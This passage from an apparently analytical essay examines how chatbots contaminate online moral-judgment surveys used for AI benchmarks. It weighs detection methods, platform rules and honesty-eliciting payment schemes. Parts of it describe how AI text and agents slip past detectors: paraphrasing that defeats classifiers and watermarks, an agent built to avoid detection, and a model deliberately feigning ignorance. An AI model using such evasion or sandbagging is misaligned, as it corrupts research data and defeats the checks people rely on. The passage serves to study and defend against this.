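e × s × (1 − H)

With H at 70%, e at 10% and s at 20%, the rise is 0.6 points. If half the participants had discussed the question, the rise would be 3 points. In the earlier invented benchmark, replacing 10% of answers with chatbot answers added 2 points, so background influence does less damage per person but could reach many more people. For an unusual scenario, such as closing the elevator on an elderly mosquito, e is practically zero unless influence spreads between topics.

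The size of the rise is perhaps less worrying than the benchmark's inability to detect when a model has changed public opinion. Suppose an update makes a popular chatbot more permissive about euthanasia, and its users' views follow over the next two years. A benchmark with fresh judgments would show close agreement at the start and at the end, so its scores would not reveal the shift. Such a change in a model is plausible. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

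Both views seem right, but about different questions. The woman's answer is accurate and should stay in if a developer wants to know whether a model's answers match what people now think. It can't count as independent support if the developer wants to know whether people would have reached the model's values without the model. Calling her answer contamination would wrongly imply that a cleaner survey could have got a truer one from her, when the answer she would have given two months ago only shows what she used to think.

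### Why survey checks can't remove it, and what could measure it

Checks on a survey session are meant to detect outside help while the participant is answering. The woman had no such help, and she could still say "no" in a supervised room with her phone in a locker. The flat trend in assisted submissions on Prolific therefore doesn't measure background influence.

Asking people about their past chatbot conversations would help only a little. Some would forget them, and the participants in the trolley experiment couldn't judge how much they were swayed by advice they had just read. Researchers can record who uses chatbots, but they can't correct for the effect by asking users how much their judgments changed.

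Comparing users with non-users is the easiest way to estimate how chatbot use affects moral judgments, but probably the most misleading, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as age. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of Americans aged 18–29 and over 65, and that 80% of the young and 60% of the old accept euthanasia (invented figures), whether or not they use ChatGPT. With Pew's usage rates of 61% for the young and 19% for the old, acceptance would be 75% among users and 66.5% among non-users, a gap of almost nine points even though ChatGPT had not changed anyone's judgment.

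Researchers can adjust for age, but non-users differ in ways that are harder to measure. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users cite lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and many worry about privacy or accuracy. People with those attitudes may well have different moral views too. Non-users are also exposed to AI indirectly. Six in ten Americans read AI summaries in search results, and a non-user can hear a chatbot's argument from a friend. Because of this exposure, comparing users with non-users would understate any real effect.

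Randomising access to a chatbot would make the groups comparable at the outset, but this helps only if their chatbot use then differs. Many people assigned to go without would use one anyway, and many non-users would ignore an invitation to start. Suppose moral conversations with a chatbot shift acceptance of euthanasia by 5 points, and 80% of the access group and 50% of the control group have them. The groups would then differ by 1.5 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 17,000 people in each group, compared with about 1,600 if everyone complied. People who agree to give up chatbots for a year would also be unrepresentative of the public.

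Randomising the topic would be easier. Each participant could discuss some moral questions, but not others, with an ordinary commercial chatbot, then answer all of them months later without help. This would keep the best feature of the experiments by Lyu and Teng while dropping the instruction to persuade. However, a researcher would still have requested the conversations, and people may listen differently when they have chosen to ask. If the chatbot's influence spread to the undiscussed questions, the estimated effect would also be too low.

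Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly over years, so they can show whether opinions change after someone starts using a chatbot. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones rules out the effect of stable differences such as upbringing, but not of events that prompt both the chatbot use and the change of opinion. Someone whose mother falls terminally ill may start asking a chatbot about her care and also rethink euthanasia because of her illness. People also drop out, and those who remain may think harder about a moral question because they know they will be asked it again.

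A panel that starts now would see relatively few people begin using chatbots. Only 5% of American non-users told Pew that they were highly likely to use one in the next year, and another 16% said they were somewhat likely to. The panel would also have no record of what current users thought before they started. Panels that asked moral questions before late 2022 have that record, but they can measure change only if they can still reach the same members and ask them again.

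## Can AI answers be told from human ones, and for how long?

Survey checks cannot detect background influence, but a chatbot that supplies an answer during the survey often leaves traces in the wording, in how the text was entered, or in the browser. Researchers can now catch most current AI agents and much pasted text. Moral benchmarks rely most on clicked ratings, however, and researchers are much less likely to detect that a real person consulted a chatbot before clicking one.

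### Judging the words

Text classifiers work best on the task they were trained on, such as the one Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West built for medical summaries. General-purpose classifiers have done worse. In research reviewed by Xu and Malkin, Lebrun and colleagues called automatic detectors completely unusable, and Wu and colleagues found even the best ones unreliable in realistic settings. Claassen and colleagues were more optimistic, but their method needed long narrative answers and a separately tuned model for each question.

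Survey answers are usually too short for that. For one open question in Xu and Malkin's drone survey, the median length was 31 words among suspected AI answers and 12 among the rest.

Rewording also makes AI text harder to detect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had one language model write passages and another paraphrase them. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher suspicion score than a random human text (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Paraphrasing cut the AUROC of one detector, DetectGPT, from 0.965 to 0.598. A detector trained by OpenAI was less affected. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human passages, it caught all the AI passages before paraphrasing and about 92% after. The passages came from GPT-2, a very old model, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for today's chatbots,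 but paraphrasing probably makes their text harder to detect too.

AI companies could help by building in a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words. But Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing reduced watermark detection to roughly chance on passages of 50 or 100 tokens (word fragments). A 31-word answer is shorter than those passages, and a single tick cannot carry a watermark.

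Human readers can sometimes recognise chatbot text too. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study independently judged how likely each response was to come from AI, and their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also pasted suspiciously or admitted to using AI. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so the 80% measures how often two imperfect methods agreed, not how accurate the raters were. Fiedler and Döpke, whom Xu and Malkin cite, found that readers barely beat chance. Xu and Malkin suspect that their own raters did well because few participants were trying to hide anything. Readers will presumably do worse as chatbots' default style becomes less distinctive and people pick up chatbot vocabulary.

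None of these methods work on a bare rating such as −3. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's own detector of chatbot text doesn't cover bounded responses either.

### How much a rating can reveal

A rating can be more typical of AI than of people, even though it has no writing style. Suppose participants rate an act from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (clearly fine), and people and AI answer as follows (invented figures).

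| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| AI | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The total variation distance (TV) between the two rows is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 0.35

TV is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector working from content alone can have an AUROC above

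½ + TV − TV²/2

In this example, the ceiling is 0.79. At any threshold, the share of AI answers a detector catches can exceed the share of human answers it wrongly flags by at most TV, which is 35 points here. The ceiling is therefore the score a detector would get with that full advantage at every threshold where it is possible.

The best possible rule here treats lower ratings as more suspicious, and its AUROC of 0.72 is below the ceiling. It achieves the full 35-point gap only when it flags every 1 and 2, which catches 85% of the AI answers and wrongly flags 50% of the human ones. Flagging only the 1s catches 60% of the AI answers and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones.

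Using the rule to clean a dataset would distort the average rating far more than the AI answers had. With 10% contamination, the average falls from 2.80 to 2.68. Deleting every 1 would then raise it to 3.51. Any filter based on the moral judgments removes people for agreeing with AI, and the benchmark is supposed to measure that agreement.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the ceiling but argue that it rises quickly as a detector gets more answers from the same source. They prove that the total variation distance (TV) between two sets of n independent answers approaches 1 exponentially as n grows, provided the two sources differ at all. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two passages to judge instead of one.

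The ratings example shows why this works. The AI never gives a 5, but people do a fifth of the time. A researcher could therefore catch every agent by flagging raters who never give a 5. If each human rating is an independent draw from the top row of the table, the share of people wrongly flagged after n ratings is 0.8ⁿ, which is 11% after 10 ratings, 1.2% after 20, and about 1 in 7,500 after 40.

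But a person's ratings aren't independent draws from the whole population's answers, because strict people are strict about most things. If 15% of participants never use the top of the scale, the rule will flag all of them however many dilemmas they rate. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers answers that depend on one another, and it requires more answers as the dependence gets stronger. It still assumes that the human and AI distributions differ, which isn't true for a person who sincerely judges as the chatbot does.

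A single worker's ratings can also come from more than one source. The argument of Chakraborty and colleagues applies fairly well to an agent that completes a whole survey, because the agent supplies every answer. But when someone asks ChatGPT about 3 dilemmas out of 40, the 37 genuine ratings make the other three harder to detect. Pooling a worker's ratings helps when one source supplied nearly all of them, the researcher knows how that source tends to answer, and few people answer the same way.

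A detector also needs more answers as AI answers become more like human ones, roughly in proportion to 1/TV². If better models reduced TV from 0.35 to 0.10, the detector would need about twelve times as many answers to be equally accurate.

### Key presses, pasting and tab switches

Paradata are records of how someone completed a survey, such as key presses, pasting, timing and switches between browser tabs. Researchers can use them to remove suspicious submissions without selecting directly on the moral judgments, even if AI and people have the same opinions.

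Keystrokes provide the most convincing evidence about typed answers, because anyone can check a flag by comparing the recorded keys with the final text. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged this way were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which might mean that some were using a proxy. The method has no measured error rate, because nobody knows which participants used AI.

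Xu and Malkin randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use a chatbot or not, so that they would know which answers were written with one. The students were poor stand-ins for online workers. They didn't browse other websites during the survey, as online workers often do, and some pasted in several paragraphs without shortening them.

Other kinds of paradata are much weaker signs of AI use. Xu and Malkin tried flagging anyone who switched tabs at least as often as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main signs of AI use for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9%, because only 46 of the 199 were suspected of using AI. Suspects and other participants made almost the same number of mouse clicks. Suspects took longer, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Screening out unusually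 fast participants would therefore have missed most suspects.

Paradata record only what happens on the survey page, and a rating produces little data because the participant just clicks a number, whereas a written reason has to be typed or pasted. The researcher might see that someone copied the dilemma or left the page before answering, but people do both for innocent reasons. As software gets better at imitating typing, keystroke records will become less useful for checking written answers too.

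### Questions that expose AI

Traditional attention checks, such as an instruction to select "somewhat agree", no longer separate AI from people. In CloudResearch's December 2025 report, *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, 91.6% of AI agents and 88.4% of people passed all four checks in a survey. Excluding respondents who failed any check would have slightly increased the proportion of agents.

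Open questions with no correct answer seem more useful. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others answered "round" or "circle". These questions take seconds, and the answers can corroborate other evidence. However, this is again largely a comparison between MTurk and Prolific, and the next generation of chatbots may answer differently.

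Xu and Malkin exposed most of the browser agents they tested by asking directly whether the participant had used AI, but a direct question did not expose OpenAI's Operator in Martherus's earlier test. Xu and Malkin also mention hiding instructions on the page that software can read but people can't see. They had only anecdotal evidence that this works, and it should fail with agents that look at the page as a person would.

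*Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* (Affonso, 2025) presents questions designed to detect AI respondents that can process images. The questions use visual tasks, such as certain optical illusions, that are easy for people but hard for the models because of their architecture. They work well, but only until someone trains a model with better vision.

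In their *Nature* comment, Panizza and colleagues argue for reversing this approach by using the limits of human reasoning, instead of the weaknesses of AI, to tell the two apart. The Swiss news site watson explains in *KI verfälscht Online-Forschung mit Fake-Umfragen* that people make systematic errors, contradict themselves and are swayed by context, while language models are designed to be correct and coherent. It may be harder to make a model imitate human errors than to make it give the right answer.

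The proposal is attractive because human limits change slowly, but it comes without accuracy figures. Suppose that 60% of people and 10% of agents make a particular reasoning error. Flagging every participant who avoids it would catch 90% of agents, along with 40% of people. With ten such tasks, flagging anyone who made at most two errors would catch 93% of agents and only 1.2% of people. That assumes the errors are independent, but people who avoid one reasoning error probably tend to avoid others. The test would therefore remove a disproportionate number of careful thinkers, whose moral judgments may differ from everyone else's.

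Models can also already fail on purpose to some extent, as Westwood's agent did with state capitals. Pretending to know fewer facts is easier than imitating a whole pattern of human errors, and current models may not be able to imitate that pattern without detailed instructions. Nobody seems to know how long this limitation will last. A person who completes all ten tasks honestly can still ask a chatbot about the moral dilemmas that follow.

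### Why most flags can be wrong

When AI use is rare, even a good detector mostly flags people. Suppose 10,000 people and agents complete a survey, and 1% of the submissions come from AI. A detector catches all 100 of these and wrongly flags 2.4% of the rest, the rate at which people failed the AI tests of Zhang and colleagues in person. It therefore flags 238 people as well, and only 30% of its 338 flags are right. In general,

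share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prevalence of AI, s is the share of AI submissions the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. If the prevalence were 10%, the same detector would be right 82% of the time. To be right 90% of the time at 1% prevalence, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11%.

Prolific's check for chatbot text combines more than 15 kinds of behaviour. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, 98.7% of the check's flags were right (its precision) and its false-positive rate was 0.6%. By the formula, both figures can be true only if AI supplied at least about 30% of the test answers. In a study where AI supplied 1% of the answers, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of at most 63%.

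The harm done by wrong flags depends on how the researcher uses them. Refusing to pay 238 honest people would be a serious injustice. Leaving them out of a benchmark removes only 2.4% of the genuine sample, and does no other harm if their opinions are typical. Their opinions may not be typical, because people who dictate their answers or struggle with English could well produce unusual records and so be flagged more often. If 60% of people judge an act wrong, leaving out an unrepresentative 2.4% could shift that share by up to 1.5 percentage points. The AI answers, which made up 1% of the sample, could have shifted it by at most 0.6 points.

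Panizza and colleagues suggest weighting each submission by its probability of being human instead of deleting flagged ones. In the example with 338 flags, each flagged submission has a 70% chance of being human. Weighting them all at 0.7 would keep some of the information from honest people, but would only reduce contamination from 1% to about 0.7%, whereas deleting them would remove it entirely. Weighting seems better when deletion would remove honest people with unusual records, and worse when the AI answers strongly favor one side.

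### What Prolific's pilot can establish

Browser checks look for signs that software is operating the survey page. They work with every type of question, including ratings, but probably miss people who consult a chatbot and enter the answers themselves.

Gordon's team at Prolific compared the company's new browser check with six other methods. Five agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity, Google and Prolific, each took the same survey 25 times. The human group was 125 Prolific members with the highest approval ratings (Retraction Watch reports 124). The last column of the table applies the base-rate formula to Gordon's results, assuming 1% of submissions come from agents.

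| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prolific's browser check | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA risk score | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Three visual traps | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Questions only AI should be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 2% |

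Mouse tracking worked because people made about 85 movements per page and most agents made 6 to 10. Gordon notes that researchers would have to recalibrate it for each survey. The visual traps flagged every agent but also nearly a third of the people, so they are a poor way to clean a sample on their own.

The browser check's perfect score is impressive, but it comes from a small sample of 125 agents and 124 people. A tool that missed 2.4% of agents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 125, and one that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would have about the same chance of passing all 124. Each error rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 2.4%. With a false-positive rate that high, only about 30% of flags would be correct if 1% of participants were agents.

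The result for agents is even less certain than it appears from these figures, because 25 runs of the same agent with the same prompt are nearly the same test repeated. The check caught all five of the different agents tested. Even if those five had been a random selection from all agents in use, the check could still plausibly miss up to 45% of the kinds in use. Prolific did include an agent that its engineers had built to avoid detection, which makes the test harder than one with only commercial products. But the same company built both that agent and the detection tool, and Westwood's complaint that outsiders can't examine the tool still applies.

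### Tests by people who don't sell the detector

CloudResearch's larger test had the same weakness. Its system caught all of more than 500 agent submissions and wrongly flagged under 1% of more than 500 human ones. But the company reported how well its statistical model classified the same submissions it was fitted to, and described no separate test set. A model nearly always does better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

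CloudResearch has since set up a contest that offers $50,000 to anyone who can build an agent that evades detection, with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as independent judges (CloudResearch, *The Bot Olympics*, 2026). Paris (2026), in a presentation also called *The Bot Olympics*, sets out the rules. Each attacker's agent completes 500 surveys, and 500 verified people complete them too. MIT assigns the identification numbers, so neither side knows which submissions are human. It then publishes the share of agents caught and the share of people wrongly flagged. Rounds recur every few months.

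This is a much better design than a company's test of its own product, especially because it penalises false positives. CloudResearch expected results from the first round within weeks of late May 2026, but according to Paris's July slides, which give no results, that round was still under way. An unclaimed prize would be evidence that detection works, but not the proof claimed in the slides, because an attacker has to beat every competing detector to win, and someone who can beat the detectors may earn more by keeping quiet. The detection rates that MIT publishes should be more informative, but they will cover only agents, so the contest can't show whether anyone can detect a person who asks a chatbot for a rating.

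Zhang and colleagues' 2.4% is the best academic measurement of the false positive rate so far, because they knew the people they tested in person were human. The rate may be higher for people at home.

The Pew Research Center has tested methods for dealing with bogus respondents of every kind, not just AI. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that removing them generally improves the data, but that no single method reliably solves the problem. This supports combining checks, although adding more also wrongly removes more people if failing any one check excludes a respondent.

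### How long the signals will last

Most of these methods work only while AI differs from people. Classifiers and readers depend on differences in writing, revealing questions on differences in preferences, and visual traps on AI's poor vision. Mouse tracking and browser checks depend on differences in how software operates a page. The tasks that Panizza and colleagues propose are based on human limits, but they too stop working once a model can imitate those limits.

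CloudResearch itself accepts that developers could, within months, remove the behaviour that exposes today's agents. Defenders will find new signals too, so detection won't necessarily fail, but a detector's accuracy in December 2025 is poor evidence of its accuracy in October 2026. Anyone who relies on detection to build a benchmark should report which version of the detector they used and when it was last tested against new agents.

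Other methods try to verify that a person is present. Researchers can supervise participants in a room or interview them on a live video call, and platforms can check identity documents. In-person supervision should keep working however fluent AI becomes. Video calls are less secure in the long run because they work only while AI cannot convincingly imitate a live human face and voice.

But verifying a person's identity and presence doesn't show that they made the judgment themselves. To establish that, researchers would have to observe the session. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as a last resort, and locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. Both are intrusive, and neither would detect a participant getting answers from a phone.

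Detecting AI agents that do the whole task therefore looks workable for now, but that may last only months. Detection of pasted reasons is already patchy and will probably get worse. No published method has a measured accuracy for detecting ratings that a person clicks after asking a chatbot. This is mainly because the person still does the clicking, and a click carries too little information to show where the judgment came from. Improvements in models are a lesser reason.

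## Can platform rules and payment keep AI use down?

Workers on Prolific face almost no penalty for using a chatbot on a study, even when the researcher has banned it. They rarely use one anyway, so fear of losing pay can't be the main reason they refrain. Stricter rules would mainly affect the few heavy users. Economists have also designed payments that reward honest answers, but these can fail when many workers copy the same chatbot or when a worker's moral views are unusual.

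### What a worker gains and risks

A worker who cares only about money gains from using a chatbot when

value of the time saved > extra chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty

Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for their five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. If a chatbot saved a worker two minutes, that time would be worth $0.50 at the same rate. If the only penalty is losing the fee, the worker gains from using the chatbot unless it raises the chance of rejection by at least 40 percentage points.

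In practice, using ChatGPT seems to add almost nothing to the risk that a submission is rejected. In the donated histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help and 99.7% of the others. The team also looked for assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI, and confirmed 61. Researchers had made a payment decision on 60 of these and approved them all.

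None of the 60 submissions was rejected, but the risk may not be zero. If researchers rejected 5% of such submissions, a sample this small would still have about a 5% chance of containing no rejections. Even then, a 5% risk of losing $1.25 would cost a worker only about six cents on average. The 60 are also unusual, because the team could confirm a ban only when it appeared in the exchange with ChatGPT, for instance because the worker had pasted in the study's instructions. Workers who do that are presumably not trying very hard to hide their use of AI.

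Many of the researchers who approved these submissions probably never noticed the AI. Those who do notice often take no action against the worker. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen chatbot text in their data. Of these, 17 blocked the workers from future studies and 13 took no action. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. They also think that Prolific's complicated rules about rejecting work lead researchers to report too few cases, though the same rules protect honest people from false accusations.

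### Why most workers still answer for themselves

Workers may use chatbots on so few submissions because a chatbot often saves little time. If chatbots usually saved time, workers who followed the inequality above would use one on far more than 1% of submissions. In the summarising experiment by Veselovsky and Ribeiro, people who admitted using ChatGPT finished the laborious task only 21.9% faster than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant where the researchers had made copying difficult. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower than the others. A moral rating takes a few seconds, so consulting a chatbot probably makes it slower.

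Workers may also fear losing their accounts. If an account would earn another $1,000 (an invented figure), a 0.05% chance of losing it cancels out a gain of $0.50. But a single rejection does little harm to an experienced worker. Researchers often require an approval rate above 98%, and someone with 1,750 submissions, the average in the donated histories, could have 34 rejected and still qualify. A newcomer with 50 submissions would be disqualified by one. Yet newcomers in Janet Xu's survey were more likely to report using AI, which suggests that fear of rejection is not the main deterrent.

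There is little direct evidence about motives. Xu and Malkin cite interviews in which Schirra and colleagues found that 17 study participants used chatbots to polish their answers, not to create them. Habit matters too, since people in the summarising experiment who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. Knowing that researchers were tracking ChatGPT use on such platforms made no significant difference, which is further evidence that fear of detection is not the main restraint. Many non-users told Xu they thought using AI was cheating.

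### Asking people not to, and making it harder

Researchers can also ask participants not to use AI, which costs nothing. Veselovsky and Ribeiro randomly divided 720 Prolific users into nine groups of about 80. Some got no request, some were asked directly not to use chatbots, and some got a hint to summarise the text in their own words. In each case, participants saw either an ordinary page, one that showed the text as an image, or one that blocked copying and pasting.

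Together, the direct request and the image cut the estimated rate of chatbot use from 27.6% to 15.9%, a fall of 42%. Blocking copying and pasting also reduced use significantly, but the hint lowered it by only about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

These results may not carry over to a moral survey in 2026. Chatbots can now read screenshots, so showing a dilemma as an image is a much weaker obstacle than it was in 2023. A participant can also retype a two-sentence dilemma in seconds. And as Veselovsky and Ribeiro point out, blocking paste deprives researchers of one of their best clues to who is using AI.

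Xu and Malkin tested a direct request on a more ordinary survey. They told 50 Prolific participants that they wanted "real opinions of real people" and asked them to agree to answer without AI. They suspected none of them of using AI, compared with four of the 50 (8%) who got no request. But a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, even before their correction for running many tests. They would have needed about 550 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

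Blocking copy and paste worked poorly on MTurk. Of 51 participants, 15 gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Seven submissions had no keystroke data, which suggests that those workers had disabled the survey's scripts. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% may have used AI, compared with 83.7% when pasting was possible. Much of that drop may not be real, because pasting was their main evidence of AI use. For a benchmark, blocking pasting may only have replaced chatbot answers with careless ones.

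A direct request therefore seems worth including, especially because it also deterred some of the browser agents Xu and Malkin tested. Its main drawback is reminding honest participants that AI may be present.

### What Prolific's guarantee pays for

Prolific verifies its members' identities before they can take part. According to Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, it added the browser check for AI agents in February 2026. Under the terms in Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, a researcher gets back twice the cost of any submission that the check rates as "low authenticity", in credit towards further studies. The offer covers studies published since 31 March 2026 that use one of four survey tools and have the check switched on. It doesn't cover a "mixed" rating, an agent that the researcher detects some other way, or a person who copies from ChatGPT.

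Prolific advertises the refund as covering agents that its checks miss, but the terms pay only for agents that its browser check catches. An agent that gets past this check costs Prolific nothing, while each one it flags costs the company twice the price of the submission. The guarantee therefore gives Prolific a good reason to keep agents out of its panel, but no direct financial reason to make the check more sensitive. (Its reputation presumably does.)

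The guarantee carries no penalty for the worker either. A researcher can approve a flagged submission, so the account holder is paid, and still collect the credit. Prolific also advises against using the check in studies that require assistive technology, because it may wrongly flag the participants. Researchers who want to include disabled people's moral judgments in a benchmark would have to take that into account.

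These measures barely affect someone who asks ChatGPT for a rating, because Prolific's separate check for chatbot text covers only open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues recommend extending checks to bounded responses such as ratings, but a single click gives a platform very little to check.

### Removing the heaviest users

A platform can learn more from a worker's whole record than from one submission. Excluding the heaviest 5% of users from the donated histories cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. That is a best case, because Sehgal's team identified those users afterwards from their private conversations, whereas a platform would have to identify them beforehand from much weaker evidence.

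Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches half of all assisted submissions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The heaviest 5% of users had ChatGPT's help on about 5.5% of their submissions. Over 1,000 studies, a worker like that would collect about 32 flags, while an average worker from the other 95% would collect about seven. Removing everyone with 16 or more flags would catch nearly all the heavy users and about 0.2% of the others. After only 50 studies, a heavy user would average 1.6 flags and other workers 0.35. A fifth of the heavy users would still have no flags, and nearly a third of the others would have at least one.

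Records of flags work much less well if the check repeatedly flags the same people by mistake. A worker who dictates answers and is wrongly flagged 3% of the time would collect 30 flags in 1,000 studies without ever using a chatbot. A platform would need to investigate such cases before removing anyone.

Only platforms can vet workers across studies, since most researchers meet a given worker once. Sehgal and colleagues recommend this vetting and note that it has improved data quality before. It could also deter habitual AI users, because a worker who was caught would lose the value of the account rather than one fee.

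### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Nobody can pay participants for correct moral judgments, because there is no answer key. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to reward honest answers instead. Participants answer two questions, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains. They give their own opinion, and they predict how everyone else will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and also for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

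points for an answer = log₂(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer with a predicted share of 25% that 50% of people choose. The predicted share is the geometric mean of people's predictions, so if everyone predicted 25%, this answer scores log₂(0.50/0.25) = 1 point. If there was only one other answer, 75% were predicted to choose it and 50% did, so it scores −0.58 points.

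The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose people who think it was wrong to close the elevator door expect 60% of participants to say "wrong", while people who think it was fine expect 40%. Someone who thinks it was wrong should then expect 60% of participants to say so, but an average prediction of only about 52% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%). To this person, "wrong" looks like the answer most likely to be more common than predicted, so answering honestly has the best expected score.

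According to *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), Prelec showed that honesty is the best strategy under the method, even for people who are sure they are in the minority. The review also cites evidence from Weaver and Prelec (2013) that the method drew more truthful answers than a solemn oath in surveys about what people would pay for something.

That evidence was collected before chatbots, when the worry was that people would misreport their opinions. A participant who asks ChatGPT may never form an opinion. The second question could make things worse, because it has a correct answer that a chatbot may be good at guessing.

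Honesty is also the best strategy only if the other participants are honest. Suppose people split evenly on a dilemma and everyone predicts an even split, but a fifth of the participants copy "wrong" from ChatGPT. The share of "wrong" answers rises to 60%, so each "wrong" answer, copied or not, earns log₂(0.60/0.50) = 0.26 points, while each honest "fine" loses 0.32.

The truth serum also needs many respondents, since it compares their predictions with the actual frequencies of answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a proof by Witkowski and Parkes that honesty may not be the best strategy when there are only three respondents. Many benchmarks have three annotators per item.

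### When copying the same chatbot pays

Peer prediction, a related family of methods, needs only one question and scores workers by comparing their answers with other workers' answers. The simplest version pays two workers whenever they agree, but then everyone can earn the maximum by always answering "wrong". A better version, correlated agreement, takes how often two workers agree on the same dilemma and subtracts how often their answers to different dilemmas match, so two workers who always answer "wrong" score zero.

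Correlated agreement can still fail badly when workers use the same chatbot. In an invented example, ChatGPT labels half of the acts in a large set of dilemmas wrong and the other half acceptable. Within each group, 90% of people agree with ChatGPT on half of the dilemmas and 30% agree on the rest. The middle column of the table shows what each pair of workers would score.

| Pair of workers | Correlated agreement | The same, within each ChatGPT verdict |
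| --- | --- | --- |
| Both answer for themselves | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18 |
| One copies ChatGPT | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |
| Both copy ChatGPT | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

A lone copier among honest workers scores 0.10, while the honest workers score 0.20. But two copiers paired with each other score 0.50. Once more than a fifth of the workers copy, copying earns more on average than answering honestly, so the payment encourages the copying it was meant to prevent.

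Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way round this. The researcher puts the same questions to a chatbot, groups them by its answers, and compares workers' answers only within each group, as in the right-hand column. In the group ChatGPT labels "wrong", workers who copy it answer "wrong" to every question, so they agree no more on the same dilemma than on different ones and score zero. Workers who answer for themselves still score above zero, because they tend to agree about which of the chatbot's verdicts are mistaken.

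The team tested this on real labels from MTurk and Prolific workers, after replacing some workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4 on every question, and others answered at random or mostly gave the majority answer. On a dataset in which Prolific workers chose between pairs of chatbot replies, the new score ranked a real worker above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for correlated agreement and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the two older scores did worse than guessing, while the new one ranked workers correctly up to 77% of the time. On comments that workers had labelled for toxicity, the new score did only slightly better than correlated agreement, at 91% compared with 89%.

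Copied answers are easier to detect when you know which chatbot workers are using. When Zhang, Pang and colleagues sorted the questions with one model and the copied answers came from another, the copied answers often still tracked human ones. Their remedy is to repeat the scoring with several models and keep each worker's lowest score.

Real chatbot users are also harder to catch than the simulated ones, who copied everything. In the invented example, copying 3 of 40 verdicts would lower a worker's expected score from 0.18 to about 0.17. If the researcher compares each answer with one other worker's, luck alone moves a score over 40 dilemmas by about 0.1 either way, so no payment based on such a score would deter occasional use.

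For moral judgments, the more serious problem is sincere disagreement. The theory assumes that workers differ only by chance or in effort. Someone whose moral views are the opposite of most people's would score −0.18 in the example, and could raise that to zero by copying ChatGPT. The scheme would therefore pay dissenters to hide the opinions that a benchmark using distributions most needs. Some of the real workers in the team's test scored below the average cheat. The paper suggests that they may also have cheated or had difficult questions, but some may have had unusual views.

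To outweigh a saving of $0.50, the bonus would also have to average at least $0.50 per honest worker, which would add at least 40% to a $1.25 fee. The bonus shrinks as honest workers become rare. If 84% of workers copied the same chatbot, an honest worker's average score would be only about 0.03. The method therefore seems most useful for finding wholesale copying in large sets of ratings, and too crude to decide anyone's pay on a moral survey.

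### Higher pay, volunteers and permission

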